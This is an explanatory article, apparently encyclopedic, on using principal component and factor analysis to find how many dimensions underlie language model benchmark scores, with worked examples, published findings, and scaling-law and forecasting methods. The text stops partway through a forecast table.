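# Principal component analysis of language model benchmark scores

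## How a table of benchmark scores is reduced to a few dimensions

Principal component analysis is a statistical method that replaces many correlated measurements with a few new ones while keeping most of the differences among the things measured. Researchers apply it, along with the related method of factor analysis, to the benchmark scores of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

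Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A set of tests shows a positive manifold when all of them correlate positively with one another. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in human mental tests in 1904 and explained it by proposing a single variable, general intelligence or g.

Compressing the scores can save money and time. New models are now often released with results on 40 or more benchmarks, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that such evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. If a few numbers per model contain most of the information, developers can skip some of the tests. A single benchmark is also an imperfect measure of an ability, since its questions may have leaked into a model's training data or its answer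 key may contain mistakes. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that several flawed measures of one ability can together give a better estimate than any of them alone.

### The score matrix

The analysis begins with a score matrix, which has one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each cell. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compiled one for 77 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The table below shows part of it, with scores in per cent (HellaSwag tests common sense).

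| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 43.8 | 77.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama-2-70b | 69.8 | 87.3 | 29.9 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 55.0 | 75.8 | 47.6 |

Llama-2-70b scores higher than the smaller Llama-2 model on every test. CodeLlama-34b, which had extra training on code, scores higher than Llama-2-70b on programming but lower on the other two tests. A good summary of the table would show both that some models are better on every test and that some are relatively better at programming.

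Tables of benchmark scores have gaps because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of their scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, assembled from public sources, has scores in only 23.3% of its cells, even after they dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest reported scores.

Ruan and colleagues filled each empty cell with the benchmark's average, ran the component analysis described below, and replaced each guess with the value that the first component implied. They repeated the last two steps until the guesses settled. The choice of method hardly matters with so few gaps, but it would matter a great deal in a table that is three-quarters empty, because every cell filled this way fits the first component perfectly and makes that component look stronger than it is.

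An analyst can avoid filling in missing scores by computing each correlation only from the models that have scores on both benchmarks, as *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) describes. Another option is to keep only the models with every score, but these are scarce. For one set of 13 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had six such models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions, regardless of which benchmarks are used.

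### Principal component analysis, step by step

With the table complete, the analyst centres it by subtracting each benchmark's average from every score in its column. Most analysts also standardise the scores by dividing them by the column's standard deviation, so that a score of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the average. Without this step, benchmarks on which models' scores vary more have more influence on the result. Ruan and colleagues centred their scores but did not standardise them, because most already ran from 0 to 1. Scores on the same scale can still vary more on one benchmark than on another. In their table, the two Llama-2 models above are 26 points apart on MMLU and 10 on HellaSwag.

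The next step is to compute the correlation matrix R, a square table of the correlations between every pair of benchmarks, with 1s along its diagonal. If Z is the standardised score matrix and N is the number of models, then R = ZᵀZ / (N − 1).

The components come from the eigenvectors of R. An eigenvector v is a list of weights, one per benchmark, that multiplication by R scales without changing their proportions, so that Rv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. By convention, the squared weights add up to 1. The variance of the weighted sum across models then equals λ, so each eigenvalue measures how much variance its component captures. The first component has the largest variance of any such sum, and each later component has the largest variance possible for a sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

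Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, and dividing an eigenvalue by that number gives the share of the variance that its component explains. Finally, the analyst projects each model onto the components by multiplying its standardised scores by each component's weights and adding up the products. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, the weights of the first component run from 0.44 to 0.46, close to the 0.447 that equal weights would give, so a model's score on that component is in effect its average standardised score.

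### A worked example

Take two maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. The two maths tests correlate at 0.9 with each other, as do the two coding tests, and every maths test correlates at 0.6 with every coding test. The correlation matrix has these components:

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Eigenvalue | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 77.5% |
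| Second component | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 17.5% |

Multiplying the matrix by equal weights for all four tests scales each weight by 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.1, which is the first eigenvalue. If the coding tests instead have negative weights of the same size, the factor is 1 + 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.7, which is the second. The other two eigenvalues are both 0.1 and correspond to differences within a pair, such as between the two maths tests.

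Suppose a model has standardised scores of 1.5 and 1.3 on two maths benchmarks and 0.5 and 0.7 on two coding benchmarks. Its score on the first component is 0.5 × (1.5 + 1.3 + 0.5 + 0.7) = 2.0, so it is well above average overall. Its score on the second is 0.5 × (1.5 + 1.3 − 0.5 − 0.7) = 0.8, so it is relatively stronger in maths than in coding. The four original scores can be approximately reconstructed from these two numbers. The estimate is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 for both maths scores and 0.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for both coding scores, each within 0.1 of the original score.

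A loading measures how strongly a benchmark is tied to a component. The term can mean either the weight itself or the weight multiplied by the square root of the component's eigenvalue, which gives the correlation between the benchmark and the component. Here the correlations are 0.88 for the first component and plus or minus 0.42 for the second. The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, so reversing every sign in the second row would make that component a lean towards coding and change nothing else.

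### The factor model

Principal components are only weighted sums of the scores. Factor analysis adds a hypothesis about where the scores come from. It assumes that a few unobserved variables, the latent factors, produce the correlations among benchmarks, and it gives each benchmark an error of its own:

scores = loadings × factors + error, or x = Lf + e.

In the equation x = Lf + e, x is one model's list of standardized scores, f its standing on each factor, L the table of loadings and e the errors. The errors include luck and anything peculiar to one benchmark, such as an answer format that some models handle badly. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the equation implies that the correlation matrix of the benchmarks is R = LLᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ has the error variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factors must then account for every correlation between different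 benchmarks, while the errors account for variance that a benchmark shares with no other. The part of a benchmark's variance that the factors explain is its communality, and the rest is its uniqueness.

Unlike factor analysis, principal component analysis has no error term. Kearns points out that, read as a factor model, it treats all variance as common variance. In the four-benchmark example, two components explain 95% of the variance, while two factors explain 90%, with an error variance of 0.1 for each benchmark. The extra 5% that the components explain is error variance.

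How much this matters in practice is less clear. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. The components and factors matched poorly beyond the strongest direction. The paper also compared each method with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The average of a model's eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its rating, compared with 0.28 for the equivalent average of components. However, that comparison covered only 13 models, and averaging components is odd because the later ones are contrasts like maths minus coding. A plain average of the task scores had a correlation of about 0.86.

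Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In exploratory analysis, every benchmark may load on every factor, and the researcher interprets the pattern afterwards. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which benchmarks belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero, and tests whether the restricted model still reproduces the correlations between benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues used exploratory analysis in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), and Ilić and Gignac used confirmatory analysis in a 2024 study.

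### One general factor or several related abilities

Even a perfect fit does not settle which factors exist. Two quite different accounts reproduce the correlations of the four benchmarks exactly.

In one account, models have a maths ability and a coding ability, which correlate at 0.67. Each benchmark loads 0.949 on the ability it tests. Two tests of the same ability then correlate at 0.949 × 0.949 ≈ 0.9, and a maths test correlates with a coding test at 0.949 × 0.67 × 0.949 ≈ 0.6.

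The other account has a general factor, a single latent factor on which every benchmark loads positively, here at 0.775. The maths benchmarks also load at 0.548 on a narrower maths factor, and the coding benchmarks load at 0.548 on a narrower coding factor. The three factors are uncorrelated. A maths benchmark and a coding benchmark share only the general factor, so their correlation is 0.775 squared, or 0.6. Two benchmarks in the same pair also share a narrower factor, which adds 0.548 squared, or 0.3, for a correlation of 0.9.

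A single general factor and two correlated abilities predict the same correlations between benchmark scores, so testing more models would not help to choose between them. The two accounts are closely related, since a general factor is one way to explain why the abilities correlate. Adding more kinds of benchmark can help, but the benchmarks must cover at least four domains in total. With two or three domains, a general factor has at least as many loadings as there are correlations to explain. With four, the abilities have six correlations among them and the factor has only four loadings to reproduce them, so it can fail.

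Exploratory analysis also involves a choice of rotation. Maimon and colleagues note that the correlations determine the loadings only up to a rotation, meaning that the analyst can replace the factors with certain mixtures of them without changing the fit. Varimax, a common rule for choosing a rotation, favours loadings that are either large or near zero, and it tends to spread the variance of a general factor over several narrower ones. If one paper reports three abilities and another reports one dominant factor, their results may therefore differ less than their abstracts suggest.

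### Choosing the number of dimensions

The simplest rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1, because a component with an eigenvalue below 1 explains less variance than a single standardised benchmark. In the worked example, the rule keeps only the first component. It discards the second, which has an eigenvalue of 0.7, even though the contrast between maths and coding is real.

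Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with thresholds computed from random data. Even random data have some eigenvalues above 1, especially when there are few models, because unrelated columns correlate slightly by chance. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a typical version of the procedure, though on features of behaviour instead of benchmark scores. It generates 500 random datasets of the same shape as the real one and keeps factors in order for as long as each real eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues of the same rank in the random datasets.

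The number of dimensions this procedure keeps can depend on which correlation matrix is used. The paper uses a reduced correlation matrix, with communalities on the diagonal in place of 1s. For the four benchmarks, the reduced matrix has eigenvalues of 3.0, 0.6, 0 and 0. When there are many models, random data give reduced eigenvalues near zero, so 0.6 is above the threshold and the analyst keeps two factors. With the ordinary matrix, the second eigenvalue is 0.7 and the random eigenvalues are near 1, so the analyst keeps only one component.

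A third way to choose the number of dimensions is to hide some known scores, predict them with one dimension, then two, then more, and keep the number that gives the smallest error. If the first maths score of the model in the example, 1.5, is hidden, fitting one component to its other three scores gives a prediction of 0.83. Two components give 1.3, because the second lets the other maths test count for more. Extra dimensions eventually make predictions worse, because they begin to fit noise in the visible scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the smallest error at two dimensions. Ruan and colleagues compared one to four components as inputs to their observational scaling laws, curves that predict performance on further tasks, and chose three.

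These rules can disagree even on a single dataset, and the number of dimensions depends partly on what the analyst wants them for. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, parallel analysis supports up to three, and in some prediction tests, using two dimensions or more than three worked better than using three.

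### Why percentages from different studies do not line up

Studies usually report how much variance their largest dimension explains, but they do not all divide by the same thing. Some give a share of total variance, which includes each benchmark's error. Others give a share of common variance, the part that all the factors explain together. The four benchmarks show how far the figures can drift apart with no change in the data:

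| Method | Largest dimension, share of total variance | Share of common variance |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 77.5% | not defined |
| Two uncorrelated factors, before rotation | 75% | 83% |
| General factor plus maths and coding factors | 60% | 67% |
| Two uncorrelated factors, after varimax rotation | 45% | 50% |

Common variance is easy to confuse with total variance. Kearns describes the largest factor found by Burnell and colleagues as explaining 33% of common variance, but this must be a share of total variance. Their three factors together explain 82%, and shares of common variance would add up to 100%.

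The form of the scores also matters. Krakauer's percentages come from standardised scores, while Ruan and colleagues only centred theirs. Other researchers first apply a logit transform, which replaces a percentage s with log(s / (100 − s)). This spreads out scores that crowd together near 0 and 100. A rise from 50% to 60% becomes 0.41 units, while a rise from 95% to 99% becomes 1.65. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the logit in their preferred predictor. *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, which addresses the related problem of choosing which benchmarks to run, reports no improvement from logit scores.

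Kearns corrects for the answers a model gets right by guessing on multiple-choice tests. The corrected score is log((s − c) / (1 − s)), where s is the model's score and c is the score expected from guessing, both written as fractions. This correction magnifies noise near the guessing level. On MMLU, where c is 0.25, the tiny models Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m score 25.3% and 26.0% in Ruan and colleagues' table. The correction puts these two scores as far apart as it puts 50% and 74%.

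The choice between raw and corrected logit scores can change the results substantially. Kearns fitted five factors to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. On raw scores, the largest factor explained 72% of the common variance. On the corrected logit scores of the same models, the three largest explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Some of that change may come from the rotation rather than the transform, since in the four-benchmark example rotation alone reduces the largest factor's share from 83% to 50%.

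## How many dimensions the studies find

Published studies have found between one and eight dimensions. The earliest study found three factors, two of them almost equal in size. Several larger studies since then have found one large dimension and at most a weak second one.

### The early studies

Burnell and colleagues took their scores from HELM, a public collection of test results, and kept 29 models and 27 tasks. Most of the models dated from 2020 to 2022, and they included GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by OpenAI to follow instructions. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors scored best on a rule that weighs fit against simplicity. Burnell and colleagues named the factors after the tasks with the highest loadings: comprehension (such as summarising news articles), language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning (mostly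 maths and pattern puzzles).

Comprehension explains 33% of the variance, reasoning 31% and language modelling 17%, based on shares recomputed from the published loadings. The paper's numbering of the factors would swap the figures for reasoning and language modelling, but this cannot be right, because only four of the 27 tasks load above 0.5 on language modelling.

The three factors correlate with one another and with two properties of the models:

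| | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.43 | | |
| Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.22 | |
| Model size (logarithm) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.44 |

With so few models, the values 0.22 and 0.23 are indistinguishable from zero. The last row is the best evidence in the paper for more than one dimension. Instruction tuning, the extra training that InstructGPT had, is associated with better reasoning and worse next-word prediction, a pattern that a single scale cannot represent.

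The three-factor model fits the data poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI) is 0.70, where researchers usually want at least 0.95, and its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0.26, where they want 0.08 or less. Burnell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and it sorted the tasks into much the same three groups. But both methods used the same 29 models, and a few of those have extreme scores. The two largest InstructGPT models score 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, where no other model scores above 1.04, and together they account for 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. One small InstructGPT model, which scores −4.00 on language modelling, accounts for more than half of the variance in those scores. A different sample of models might well have produced different factors.

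In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) used 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a site that ran open models through a common set of tests. He dropped the tests on which many models did no better than guessing, which left 22, including 19 MMLU subjects. One factor explained 85% of the variance, and he got the same figure for 88 models on the ten tasks of an older leaderboard, GLUE. On the larger dataset, parallel analysis suggested keeping a second factor. Ilić rejected it because it correlated at 0.8 with the first, was the main factor for only one test, and raised the variance explained only to 87%.

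A follow-up, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), covered 591 models and 12 tests. Ilić and Gignac used a theory of human abilities to predict four factors (reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) with a general factor above them. The prediction failed because the fitted model contained negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one or two factors fitted poorly. They then tried a general factor for all 12 tests plus a narrower one for the knowledge and reading tests, and allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what these factors explained. This version had a CFI of 0.98 and an RMSEA of 0.09, but the fit is weaker evidence for the model than these figures suggest, because they adjusted it after seeing the problems with earlier versions.

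In that model the general factor explains 66% of the variance. Later papers often cite 85% instead. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, for example, give the 2023 figure of 85% for the 2024 data, which cover 591 models and 12 tests. The 2024 figure is lower partly because the tests are more varied and correlate less, at 0.73 on average compared with 0.84 in 2023. The rest of the drop comes from the method. With a mean correlation of 0.73, the first principal component of 12 tests must explain at least (1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12 = 75% of the variance, so about half of the drop would have disappeared if Ilić and Gignac had reported a principal component.

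### One large component and a faint second

One dimension still dominates with newer models and harder tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

The first component captures less of the variance when the benchmarks are more varied. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes games, video questions and tasks in which a model operates a computer, along with maths and coding. Its first component captures about half of the variance, and the benchmarks' weights on it are all positive and fairly even.

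The second component is only slightly larger than random data would give. It has positive weights on tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as doing office work or operating a computer, and negative weights on vision tests and very hard maths. The five models with the highest scores on it are all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest are all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI considers the effect small but real because it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding.

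### An index that assumes one dimension

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, have the same difficulty in Epoch AI's example, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

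A logit transform turns the formula into α(C − D), so the index is in effect a one-factor model of logit scores, with the slope as the loading. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores that exist. Two models tested on different benchmarks can therefore get comparable values, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

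The index assumes that one dimension is enough, so the evidence for this is how well the index reproduces the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variance on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models score lower than predicted and Gemini models score higher. This resembles the second component above, though the two analyses share much of their data. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may have a low general score despite great skill in one field, and it publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity.

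### Two dimensions for predicting missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two dimensions best predicted hidden scores in their table of 133 benchmarks. The table includes several models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They also got the best predictions with two dimensions when they learned the dimensions from older models and predicted the scores of newer ones.

They also looked at parts of the table with no missing scores. For 42 models on four benchmarks, one component explains 90% of the variance and two explain 98%. For 11 models on seven benchmarks, the figures are 78% and 91%. These parts are too small to show much about the other 120 or so benchmarks, so the evidence for two dimensions comes mainly from prediction.

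Their predictor, BenchPress, first converts percentages to logits and standardises each benchmark. It then models each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u · v.

Here u is a pair of numbers for the model and v is a pair for the benchmark, and u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. It uses only the scores that exist, and a penalty on large values keeps it from fitting noise. It then converts the results back to percentages. The model offset also differs from model to model, so BenchPress describes each model with three numbers, one more than the two dimensions in the paper's headline.

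When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and filled them in, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. The completed table ranked two models correctly 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart. GPT-5.5, given the scores of five similar models, did about as well (4.7 points) when the names were hidden and better (3.5 points) when they were shown, perhaps because it had memorized published results.

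Prediction accuracy varies widely between scores. Predictions are more accurate for models that have many known scores and closely resemble other models, and for benchmarks that correlate strongly with another benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate the risk of error from these factors. Among the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated risk, the median error was 1.8 points.

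A harder test covered 27 models released between early and late 2025. For each one, BenchPress used only the scores of models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The improvement is partly an artefact, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. Models in the table have 31 scores on average, so with ten known, about a third of the errors are zero by definition. Known scores also count as zero errors in the result that five well-chosen benchmarks recover a model's scores to within 3.9 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose those five using the same table they tested them on.

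### Why the counts differ

Benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the models span a wide range of ability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It notes that a long span of release dates raises this figure, because models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured the effect with a statistic called effective dimensionality, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the eigenvalues. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance and k if k components share it equally. The statistic is 1.6 for the four maths and coding benchmarks of the worked example, and 1.7 for 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard's second version. Sha and Zhao then sorted the models by average score and recomputed the statistic in groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the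 upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. A count from a mixed population may therefore be too low for the leading models, which people most often want to compare.

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models, MATH (competition maths) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories) correlate at about 0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, they correlate at −0.64. Five other pairs of benchmarks are also negatively correlated in the subset, so it has no positive manifold, the pattern in which all benchmarks correlate positively. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. But controlling for size within the subset barely changes the correlation, so the way those models were selected or trained probably matters too.

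Several near-copies of one test strengthen the first component, though unusual tests can weaken it. On the same leaderboard, MMLU-Pro and BBH, a reasoning suite, correlate at 0.96, and dropping MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Dropping IFEval, a test of following instructions, changes it by 0.30. Haznitrama and colleagues gave at most ten models a set of picture puzzles from human intelligence testing, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues could find a language modelling factor because HELM has four language modelling tests, while the later studies have none.

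Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five most similar models. This can create correlations of its own, and a comparison with random data accounts for them only if the random tables have the same gaps and are filled in the same way. Choosing the number of dimensions by prediction accuracy has a different bias. Some models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table have only 15 scores, too few to estimate many separate abilities, so a third dimension could be real and still make predictions worse.

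**Questions or whole benchmarks.** A single answer is a very noisy measurement, and averaging many answers removes most of the noise. Suppose 200 questions all measure one ability and each pair correlates at 0.1. The first component of the 200 questions explains only 10% of the variance. If an analyst groups them into two benchmarks of 100 questions each, the two scores correlate at 0.92 and the first component explains 96%, although the questions still measure only one ability.

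Real data show the same kind of gap. Sha and Zhao report an effective dimensionality of 1.1 for MMLU-Pro's 14 subject scores and 6.8 for its individual questions. For BigCodeBench, a programming test, the effective dimensionality of the individual questions is 29, but only eight components are larger than in shuffled data, and only the first clearly reproduces when Sha and Zhao split the models into two halves. They warn that subject or category scores can also exaggerate the number of dimensions. On a test of how well models call software functions, the second component explains 26% of the variance in category scores but 5% in question scores.

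The correlations among Burnell and colleagues' three factors are consistent with a general factor. A general factor that loads at 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling reproduces all three correlations in the first table above. In that case, comprehension is the general factor, and the other two abilities are partly separate from it. However, three abilities are too few to test this idea.

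### What the smaller dimensions mean

The first component looks similar in most studies, while the labels on the others keep changing:

| Study | Models | Tests | What the other dimensions separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction, as three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Knowledge and reading from the other tests |
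| Epoch AI | not stated | 2023 or later | Agent tasks from vision and hard maths |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Coding and long documents from web search and competition maths |

Ruan and colleagues' second component emphasises maths and coding together, and their third mainly programming.

The last two rows of the table may describe the same component. Epoch AI's second component has Claude models at one end, and four of the five models at the coding end of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's component are also versions of Claude. Maths is at the opposite end from Claude in both analyses. But agent tasks are at the Claude end in Epoch AI's analysis, while web search, which is also an agent task, is at the maths end in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's.

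Their second dimension could also reflect the age of the benchmarks. Those at one end include MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, from 2023 and 2024, and those at the other include two maths contests held in 2026. Few models have scores on benchmarks from both ends, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed the dimension from a table in which more than three-quarters of the scores are estimates.

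## Predicting new scores from the components

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's BenchPress predicts missing scores in an existing table. Components can also help predict how performance on a new task will change as models improve, and researchers have used them to forecast the scores of future models.

### Observational scaling laws

Developers often predict performance from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Within one family, such as the Llama 2 models that Meta trained in several sizes with the same recipe, error falls fairly regularly as compute grows. But most families have only three to five sizes, which gives few points for fitting a curve, and a curve fitted to one family does not apply to another. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, phi-2 scores 58% on MMLU and Llama-2-7b scores 44%, although phi-2 took about a quarter of the compute.

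Their solution is to put the principal components between compute and the task. The method has three equations:

benchmark score ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ log C + ν

logit of the target score ≈ β · S + α

S is a short list of a model's capabilities, estimated by its scores on the first three components, and γ holds a benchmark's weights on those components. C is training compute. Each model family has its own θ, the rate at which it gains capability as compute grows, and its own ν, the level it starts from. For a given target task, β and α are the same for all families. Because the last equation predicts a logit, the predicted score follows a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

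Only the middle equation involves compute. An analyst who has a model's benchmark scores can skip it, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developers keep the compute secret.

The middle equation does allow a conversion into more familiar units. Within the Llama 2 family, β · S + α should be a straight line in log compute, w log C + b. Ruan and colleagues fit w and b to the Llama 2 models and then solve for compute:

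log C̄ = (β · S + α − b) / w.

The result, C̄, is the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to do equally well on the task. For multiplying two-digit numbers, their fit has w = 2.22 and b = −4.45, with logarithms to base 10 and compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. CodeLlama-34b's benchmark scores give β · S + α = 2.40, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 92%. Its Llama-2-equivalent compute is therefore about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the 5.1 × 10²³ used to train it. For unscrambling words, its equivalent is at most 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about half its training compute. The equivalent is calculated separately for each task, so it can vary widely for a single model.

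The data cover 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks are MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval, and tests of school science, maths word problems, common misconceptions and pronoun puzzles (one test in English and one multilingual). The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explain about 97%. Within families, the first component rises almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9), while the later components follow compute less closely.

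### Tests on stronger and later models

For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7b and predicted the scores of the 30 models with more. They began with four tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Earlier researchers had called these tasks "emergent" because accuracy seemed to jump from near chance to high levels at a certain scale. With dozens of models on the graph, the jumps became steep but smooth curves. Predictions from the components had much lower errors than predictions from compute.

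For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute cutoff between weaker and stronger models to a quarter of its usual value, because many models below the usual cutoff already had nearly perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K, the test of maths word problems, from the inputs.

The smaller components matter a lot in some of these fits. For subtraction, the weight on the third component is 39.6, compared with 6.0 on the first. When the fit is expressed in terms of the original benchmarks, the largest weight is on the multilingual pronoun puzzles. If a model with a predicted subtraction score of 50% scored ten points higher on those puzzles and the same on everything else, its predicted score would rise to 97%. There is no obvious reason why pronouns should matter so much for subtraction, and the weight may reflect peculiarities of the models in the sample.

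The comparison with compute is also not quite fair, because developers know a model's compute before they train it but can calculate its components only after training and testing it. The method is therefore better suited to predicting how an existing model will do on a new task than to predicting how future models will do. Compute alone also did reasonably well on BBH, perhaps because averaging over its many tasks removes noise.

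**Agents.** Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model takes many actions in a row. HumanEval had the largest weight for both, which suggests that programming skill matters for such tasks. The predictions for GPT-4 were accurate, but this could be luck because the test set had only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When they held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

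**Chain-of-thought.** A developer may want to know whether a technique that helps small models will also help large ones. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for GSM8K with direct answers, with chain-of-thought prompting (the model writes out its reasoning first), and with self-consistency (the model reasons five times and the most common answer counts). The fitted curves imply these accuracies:

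| Method | At Llama-2-7b's compute | At Llama-2-70b's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 17% |
| Chain-of-thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

The last column is an extrapolation because the fit excluded the larger models. Chain-of-thought gains much more from scale than self-consistency does. Twelve well-chosen models were enough to recover these trends, so a researcher can run this kind of analysis without testing all 47.

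The best evidence for the method comes from tests on models that did not exist or were not available to Ruan and colleagues when they published their predictions in May 2024. By September they had tested the equations on 20 such models, including Llama-3.1-405B. The predictions remained accurate for the emergent tasks. They were less accurate for GSM8K with direct answers, though still better than predictions from compute. However, four months is a short time, and many of the new models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, were successors to models in the original data.

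### Forecasting future models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for forecasting the best scores that AI agents would reach at a future date. Each method starts from either release date or training compute. Two predict the benchmark score directly with a sigmoid. The other four first use a straight line to predict a measure of general capability, either the first component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, and then fit a sigmoid from that measure to the benchmark score. The component has to be forecast because a future model has no benchmark scores from which to compute it.

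The backtest used 38 models and the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard's second version. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the leading scores in the next. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error, on a scale where 1 is the full range of scores:

| Intermediate step | From compute | From release date |
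|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method predicted the first component from a model's release date, then used that component to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error was about eight percentage points. For their final forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues replaced the first component with the Elo rating, because almost all leading models have one, while many lack some of the benchmark scores.

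They made forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and for RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning and gives human experts a score of 1. The forecasts depend on elicitation, the effort that goes into the prompts, tools and surrounding software that help a model work as an agent. For January 2026 they were:

| Benchmark | Little elicitation | Much elicitation |
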